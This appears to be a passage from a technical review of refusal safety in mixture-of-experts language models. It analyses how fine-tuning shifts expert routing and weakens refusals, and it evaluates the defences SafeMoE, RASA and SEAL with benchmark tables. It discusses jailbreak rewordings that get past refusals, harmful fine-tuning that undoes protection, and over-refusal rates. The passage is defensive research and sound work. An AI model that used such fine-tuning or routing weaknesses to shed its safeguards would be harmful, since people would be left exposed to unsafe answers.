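Safety routing drift is based on KL divergence, so it measures the size of a routing change but not whether the model uses its safety-critical experts more or less. In the running example, suppose A is the safety-critical expert. Raising its logit from 2.0 to 4.0 nearly doubles its weight and gives a drift of 0.46. Lowering it to −0.2 instead gives almost the same drift but removes A from the selection. If A supports refusal, the two changes should have opposite effects on safety.

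Kim and colleagues examine the use of individual experts, but they select the experts that harmful prompts activate most strongly in the original model. This is a weak way to identify safety-critical experts, because an expert that is strongly active on the last token of any prompt would rank highly even if it had nothing to do with refusal. The definition they take from earlier work also requires that refusals fall when the expert does not contribute, which their ranking does not test.

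Their comparison also leaves out the most relevant model, one given ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca. It shows how often the top-ranked experts run in the original model and in one fine-tuned with their protective method, which makes those experts more active than they were originally. The paper therefore provides no direct evidence that harmless fine-tuning makes a model use its safety-critical experts less.

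To find out, researchers could use one set of prompts to identify the experts whose contribution affects refusal in the original model. They could then use a different set to measure how often the model selects those experts, and with what weights, before and after harmless fine-tuning. Comparing them with other experts that were used equally at the start would show whether use of the safety-critical experts fell more. Separate prompts matter because experts chosen for being unusually active on one set will tend to look less active on another, even if the model hasn't changed.

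### Restoring the original routes

The most direct way to test whether drift causes unsafe answers is to undo the drift and leave everything else as it is. Xiaomi did something similar for load balance by putting MiMo-V2.6-Pro's old router weights back. That would have no effect on a model fine-tuned with LoRA on its attention layers, because its router weights never changed. The researchers would have to restore the routing choices themselves:

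1. Run the original model on a harmful prompt and record the selected experts and their weights for every token and layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same prompt, but make each layer use the recorded experts and weights.
3. Let the model write its answer, and compare how often it refuses with and without the recorded routing.

The reverse test puts the fine-tuned model's routing into the original model. If drift alone can weaken refusal, the original model should begin to answer harmful prompts. The possible causes predict different results:

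| Why refusals fell | Fine-tuned model with original routing | Original model with fine-tuned routing |
|---|---|---|
| Router drift | Refuses again | Refuses less |
| Other effects of the new attention weights | Still answers | Still refuses |
| Both, independently | Refuses in some cases | Refuses somewhat less |

Forcing the layer to run its original experts would probably restore refusal only partially, even if drift matters a great deal. In the four-expert example, running A again would leave the third number in the hidden state at 0.6 instead of 1. If A's contribution to refusal is proportional to that number, running A with its old weight would restore only 60% of the contribution.

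The test also needs controls, because forcing a model to use unfamiliar routing can damage its answers. Llama Guard would probably label meaningless text as safe, so a lower harmfulness score could mean the model had broken down. Researchers should count refusals and check that the model still answers harmless questions well. They could also force the model to use the routing from a different prompt of the same length. If that reduced unsafe answers just as much, the reduction would not depend on the original routing.

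Restoring the original model's routing is harder for answers than for prompts. That routing exists only for text the original model has processed, and the original model may have refused where the fine-tuned model writes something else. Researchers can restore the routing for the prompt alone, which is simple but lets the routing drift during the answer. Or they can run the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, feed it each new word of the answer, and copy its routing.

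Another useful test would restore the selected experts but not the weights the router assigned them, as Ma and colleagues do in reinforcement learning. If that brought back as many refusals as restoring both, the damage would come from switches between experts. If it brought back none, the damage would come from changes in how much weight each expert gets, which KL divergence detects more readily.

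### Who has run the test

Kim and colleagues have run a version of this experiment. The conference slides for their published paper, *SafeMoE* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026), include a chart of harmfulness during fine-tuning, with and without the original model's routing weights. Restoring the original routing made the answers less harmful.

This is much better evidence than the correlation, because the two conditions differ only in routing. It suggests that drift accounts for some of the unsafe answers. But the slides present it as an analysis of fine-tuning with harmful examples, so it doesn't show that drift matters after training on harmless data. The chart also doesn't name the model or give the scores, and the slides don't mention checking whether the model still answered ordinary questions properly, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost refusal came back.

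Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran a restoration test on OLMoE after training all its weights to refuse harmful requests, including three kinds reworded to get past its refusals. Before this training, 10% to 47% of its answers were harmless, depending on the kind of rewording. Afterwards, 99% or 100% were.

They then ran the trained model with the original model's routing while it processed each prompt and its own routing while it generated the answer. The share of harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%, so restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement.

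The forced routing did not simply break the model's ability to refuse. Liang and colleagues trained another version of OLMoE by changing selected experts with the routing held fixed, and separately adjusting the router to keep its choices consistent. In the same test, this model's share of harmless answers fell by only 4 to 6 points.

This shows that routing can greatly affect refusal without any change to the model's weights. Routing is not the whole explanation, though, because the fully trained model was still safer than the original when it used the original's routing. Some of the drop may be because its experts had learned to refuse under the new routing, and the old routing sent prompts to experts with less of that training. That could not happen in Kim and colleagues' LoRA runs, where the experts never changed.

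Neither experiment tested a model that stopped refusing after harmless fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues have most of what they need for such a test, since they fine-tuned three models on Alpaca and recorded how drift and harmfulness changed. Restoring the original routing in those models and counting refusals as well as unsafe answers would show how much of the harm came from drift.

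## Keeping harmful prompts on their original experts

Restoring a model's original routing works as an experiment, but a finished product would have to run the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. Kim and colleagues instead train the model to keep its original routing, using a method called SafeMoE that adds short corrective steps to ordinary fine-tuning. SafeMoE greatly reduced unsafe answers in all eight models they tested, but it is less clear that preserving the routing was the reason.

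### The penalty and its schedule

SafeMoE works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, run the safety-aligned model on 100 harmful instructions, and record its routing scores for the last token of each one in every MoE layer.
2. Fine-tune the model normally on the new data.
3. After each pass over the new data, train on the 100 instructions in small batches, adjusting the model so that its routing moves back towards the recorded scores.
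4. Return to normal fine-tuning, and repeat until training ends.

The corrective steps minimise this loss, where $z^{(\ell)}$ and $z'^{(\ell)}$ are the original and current router logits in layer $\ell$, and $D_h$ is the set of harmful instructions:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D_h}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{(\ell)}(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z'^{(\ell)}(x)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

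The loss requires only the routing that the harmful instructions produced, not answers to them. In a typical run, the model processes about 300 harmful instructions alongside 16,500 training examples (three passes through 5,500). For OLMoE, the corrections added 17 seconds to an 809-second run, or 2.13%. Using more harmful instructions made the model safer, but the overhead rose roughly in proportion.

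The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between the experts' logits, so the penalty depends more on the highest-ranked experts. In the running example, with logits of (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.2), a temperature of 0.1 raises expert A's probability from 43% to 99%. The table shows the penalty for three changes.

| Change in routing | Penalty at $\tau$ = 1 | Penalty at $\tau$ = 0.1 |
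|---|---|---|
| C narrowly replaces B | 0.0009 | 0.0015 |
| A's logit falls by 0.7, and A drops out | 0.057 | 2.33 |
| A's logit rises by 0.7 | 0.061 | 0.055 |

At the lower temperature, the penalty is large for losing A but still very small for switching from B to C. It also becomes lopsided, because lowering A's logit incurs about 43 times the penalty of raising it by the same amount. Kim and colleagues considered temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3 and chose the lowest that reduced accuracy on the new task by no more than 1%.

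### Results when the data contained harmful examples

Kim and colleagues' main experiments used the previous section's mixture of SAMSum dialogue summaries and harmful examples, and a similar mixture with SQL database queries in place of the summaries. They compared SafeMoE with four other defences. The table includes one of these, SafeInstr, which adds examples of safe answers to the training data. The harmfulness scores come from JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful prompts, so one point corresponds to one answer.

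| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeMoE | Task score, ordinary / SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 | 49.3 / 48.9 |
| OLMoE, SQL | 0 | 64 | 41 | 17 | 58.5 / 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 | 50.4 / 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, SQL | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 | 70.2 / 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 | 52.0 / 51.0 |
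| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 | 70.1 / 69.1 |

SafeMoE had the lowest harmfulness score in all six settings and lost at most one point on the task. Its weakest result was OLMoE on SQL, where the model still gave unsafe answers to 17 prompts it had handled safely before fine-tuning.

The result also held on a second set of harmful instructions, HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues assembled. After fine-tuning on summaries, SafeMoE reduced the harmfulness score from 79.7 to 6.3 for OLMoE, from 33.0 to 10.0 for Qwen1.5-MoE, and from 83.0 to 3.3 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

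Kim and colleagues used a harsher test for five larger models, fine-tuning them on 500 harmful examples and nothing else. They measured general ability with 570 questions from a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Harmfulness before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE | MMLU: before / ordinary / SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 | 85.4 / 77.5 / 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.6 / 89.1 / 88.8 |
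| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 83.3 / 80.7 / 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 90.4 / 89.5 / 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 78.9 / 66.5 / 78.4 |

These results show that the method works with very different router designs, including Llama 4 Scout's, which selects one routed expert per token. They provide less evidence about the trade-off with learning, because the training data contained no useful task.

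Kim and colleagues report no experiment with SafeMoE on purely harmless data. They fine-tuned three models on Alpaca to measure drift, but without SafeMoE's penalty. They also varied the share of harmful examples in the summarisation data and report that SafeMoE kept harmfulness down as the share rose, but they give no score for a share of zero. The method would probably help after harmless fine-tuning too, since that usually does less damage. But the evidence so far is that it stops a model from learning from harmful examples to comply with harmful requests, which may be a different problem.

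### What the penalty changes besides routing

Because the LoRA runs never changed the router's weights, SafeMoE could correct the routing only by changing the hidden states that reach the router.

Those hidden states also reach the experts and later layers. In the previous section's example, the third number in the hidden state measures how harmful a request appears, and fine-tuning lowers it from 1 to 0.6. This lowers A's logit, so SafeMoE would adjust the attention weights to raise the number again. The router would select A again, but every later layer would also receive a stronger signal that the request is harmful, so refusals could recover even if A did not contribute to them.

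Applying the penalty only to layers 8 to 15 of OLMoE made it about as safe as applying it to all 16 layers. Layers 12 to 15 alone worked much better than lower ones. Kim and colleagues tried the upper layers because drift was largest there. But a penalty on layer 15 can change the attention weights in every layer up to 15, while a penalty on layer 3 cannot change layers 4 to 15. The upper layers would therefore be a better place for the penalty even if their routers were no more important for refusal.

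SafeMoE also made the top-ranked experts for harmful prompts more active than they originally were. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to give these experts more weight rather than to reproduce their recorded weights. The lopsided penalty could be another reason, since at a low temperature it penalises overshooting only slightly. Some of the safety may therefore come from strengthening these experts' role rather than from preventing drift.

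When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all of OLMoE's weights on the summarisation data, SafeMoE reduced the harmfulness score from 58 to 2 and added 2.30% to the training time. They take this as further evidence that routing is central, because the model still refused even though the experts could change. But the penalty could also change the experts, since the routing in each layer depends on the output of experts in earlier layers. The result therefore shows that SafeMoE works in full fine-tuning, but not that it works because of routing.

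### Comparisons that would help

For full fine-tuning, the most obvious missing comparison is a frozen router without the penalty. Another useful test would block the penalty's gradient at the router's input, so that the penalty changes only the router's weights. If that version reduced unsafe answers just as much, repaired attention weights could not explain the reduction.

The penalty should also be compared with an equal amount of training on refusals. SafeInstr comes closest to this comparison. It adds 1.98% to OLMoE's training time and was much less effective than SafeMoE, but it mixes its safe examples with the rest of the data, while SafeMoE trains on the harmful instructions separately. A fairer test would use the same 100 instructions and the same schedule, but train the model to reproduce its original refusals.

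Another useful control would be to apply the penalty to 100 harmless instructions. If harmfulness fell almost as much, the benefit would come from keeping the model close to its starting point in general, rather than from protecting the routes of harmful prompts.

Kim and colleagues also don't report whether SafeMoE makes models refuse more harmless requests. Liang and colleagues found signs that it does when they used SafeMoE as a baseline in training models against jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past refusals. On XSTest, refusals of safe prompts rose from 17% to 22% for OLMoE and from 5% to 23% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Liang and colleagues didn't test the same training without SafeMoE's penalty, so the jailbreak training itself may have caused the increase.

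In that comparison, SafeMoE gave little protection against jailbreaks. Depending on the kind of rewording, OLMoE's share of harmless answers rose by only 6 to 8 points, from 10–47% to 18–53%. This is not surprising, because SafeMoE is designed to preserve existing refusals and the original model already answered most of these prompts.

### Repairing experts while the router is frozen

Liang and colleagues worry about almost the opposite problem from Kim and colleagues. They think safety training can make a model refuse by rerouting harmful prompts to experts that are already safe, leaving the unsafe ones unchanged. They call this an alignment shortcut. A new jailbreak could then reach the unsafe experts by another route.

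Their method, RASA (routing-aware safety alignment), trains the experts and the router at different times:

1. Collect pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one that the model refuses and a reworded one that it answers.
2. For each expert, calculate how much more often it runs on the reworded prompts than on the refused ones. Select the 10–15% of experts with the largest differences.
3. Freeze the router and train only those experts to refuse the reworded prompts.
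4. Freeze the experts and train the router, using a KL penalty that brings its average routing on the reworded prompts closer to its average on the refused ones.
5. Repeat for three rounds.

Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the selected experts, which are linked to successful jailbreaks, whereas Kim and colleagues use the term for experts that support refusal.

After training on three kinds of rewording, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless answers to 98–100% of such prompts, up from 10–47% for OLMoE and 4–9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models also refused 24% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 17% for OLMoE and 5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Full fine-tuning on refusals made Qwen3-30B-A3B refuse 50–97% of these safe prompts.

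In one control, Liang and colleagues trained only OLMoE's router to route reworded prompts like refused ones, without repairing any experts. The share of harmless answers fell from 47% in the original model to 18% for one kind of rewording, and from 10% to 8% for another. So giving a prompt the average routing of a refused prompt does not necessarily make the model refuse it. The test is imperfect because the training penalty compares averages over a batch, so individual tokens may still have gone to different experts.

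The evidence that RASA selects the right experts is weaker. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' original weights, the share of harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. When they restored an equal number of randomly chosen experts, it fell only to 92%. But training had never changed most of those random experts, so restoring their weights had no effect.

Training randomly chosen experts from the start is a better control. In OLMoE, this worked just as well against the kind of rewording used in training, but it raised refusals of safe prompts by a further 22 to 72 percentage points. Choosing experts carefully therefore seems to matter more for avoiding unnecessary refusals than for stopping a familiar jailbreak.

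RASA also changes a different part of the model from where SafeMoE was most effective. In OLMoE, 86–96% of the selected experts were in the first four layers. This concentration may partly reflect variation between batches, because the differences in expert use were spread almost evenly across layers when Liang and colleagues averaged them over all batches.

The RASA experiments did not include fine-tuning a repaired model on new data, so it is unknown whether the repair would last. RASA could in principle complement SafeMoE by improving refusals before release, which SafeMoE would then preserve during later fine-tuning.

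### Training the experts that always run

To make refusal less dependent on routing, *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains only the shared experts, which process every token. It attaches LoRA modules to these experts and trains the modules on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The modules amount to at most 0.25% of the model's parameters.

They then tested how easily fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples for three passes could undo the protection. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each model answered.

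| Model | Original | With SEAL | Original after harmful fine-tuning | SEAL after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 86.9 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 | 8.5 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.1 |

SEAL made all four models safer, but much of the protection disappeared after harmful fine-tuning. Even with SEAL++, a variant that limits changes to neurons that respond strongly to harmful prompts, the models answered 34–88% of those prompts. Fine-tuning can still change a shared expert's weights and the hidden states it receives. Meng and colleagues did not test harmless fine-tuning.

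When the shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE were trained with SEAL++, the model answered 13.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 22.2% when a similar number of parameters in routed experts were trained instead. Training both reduced the rate to 8.2%. Meng and colleagues state in their abstract that combining SEAL with a router-level defence can lower the rate to 4.8%. But that figure matches a test in which they trained shared and routed experts together, and they leave combinations with router defences to future work.

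SEAL cannot help models that have no shared experts, such as OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. An alternative for these models might be to spread safety expertise more widely, as Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *MESA*.

### A check before release

Low drift should not be the condition for releasing a fine-tuned model. Full safety training changed OLMoE's routing on jailbreak prompts 5 to 9 times as much as RASA did in Liang and colleagues' tests, yet almost all of the model's answers were harmless either way. The original model had no drift at all and was the least safe of the three. A developer should decide on release by testing refusals, and use drift to help explain any failure:

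1. Give the starting and fine-tuned models the same harmful prompts, with the system prompt and settings that users will have. Include plain and reworded requests on several topics, and keep all of them out of the fine-tuning data and any routing penalty.
2. Count refusals, unsafe answers and meaningless answers separately, and check a sample by hand.
3. Test safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with ordinary questions on the same topics. This shows whether the model has begun to refuse too much or has lost ability.
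4. Measure top-*k* overlap and KL divergence on the harmful prompts and on general text, and compare both with the noise floor.
5. Repeat the refusal tests after any later change to the model, such as merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision.

A hundred prompts are too few to establish that unsafe answers are rare. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 independently chosen prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If it gives none to 1,000 prompts, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

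The refusal and drift results together suggest what to do next:

| Refusals of harmful prompts | Drift on harmful prompts | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| As frequent as before | Near the noise floor | Release the model if it also passes the tests on safe prompts |
| As frequent as before | Large | Test more topics and rewordings first, in case refusals have weakened elsewhere |
| Less frequent | Near the noise floor | Do not release; change the data or add refusal training, because a routing penalty would have little to correct |
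| Less frequent | Large | Do not release; restore the original routing on the failed prompts, and try a routing penalty if refusals return |

If the developer tries a remedy, the final test should use new harmful prompts, because a remedy chosen for its results on the first set will tend to look better on that set than it really is.
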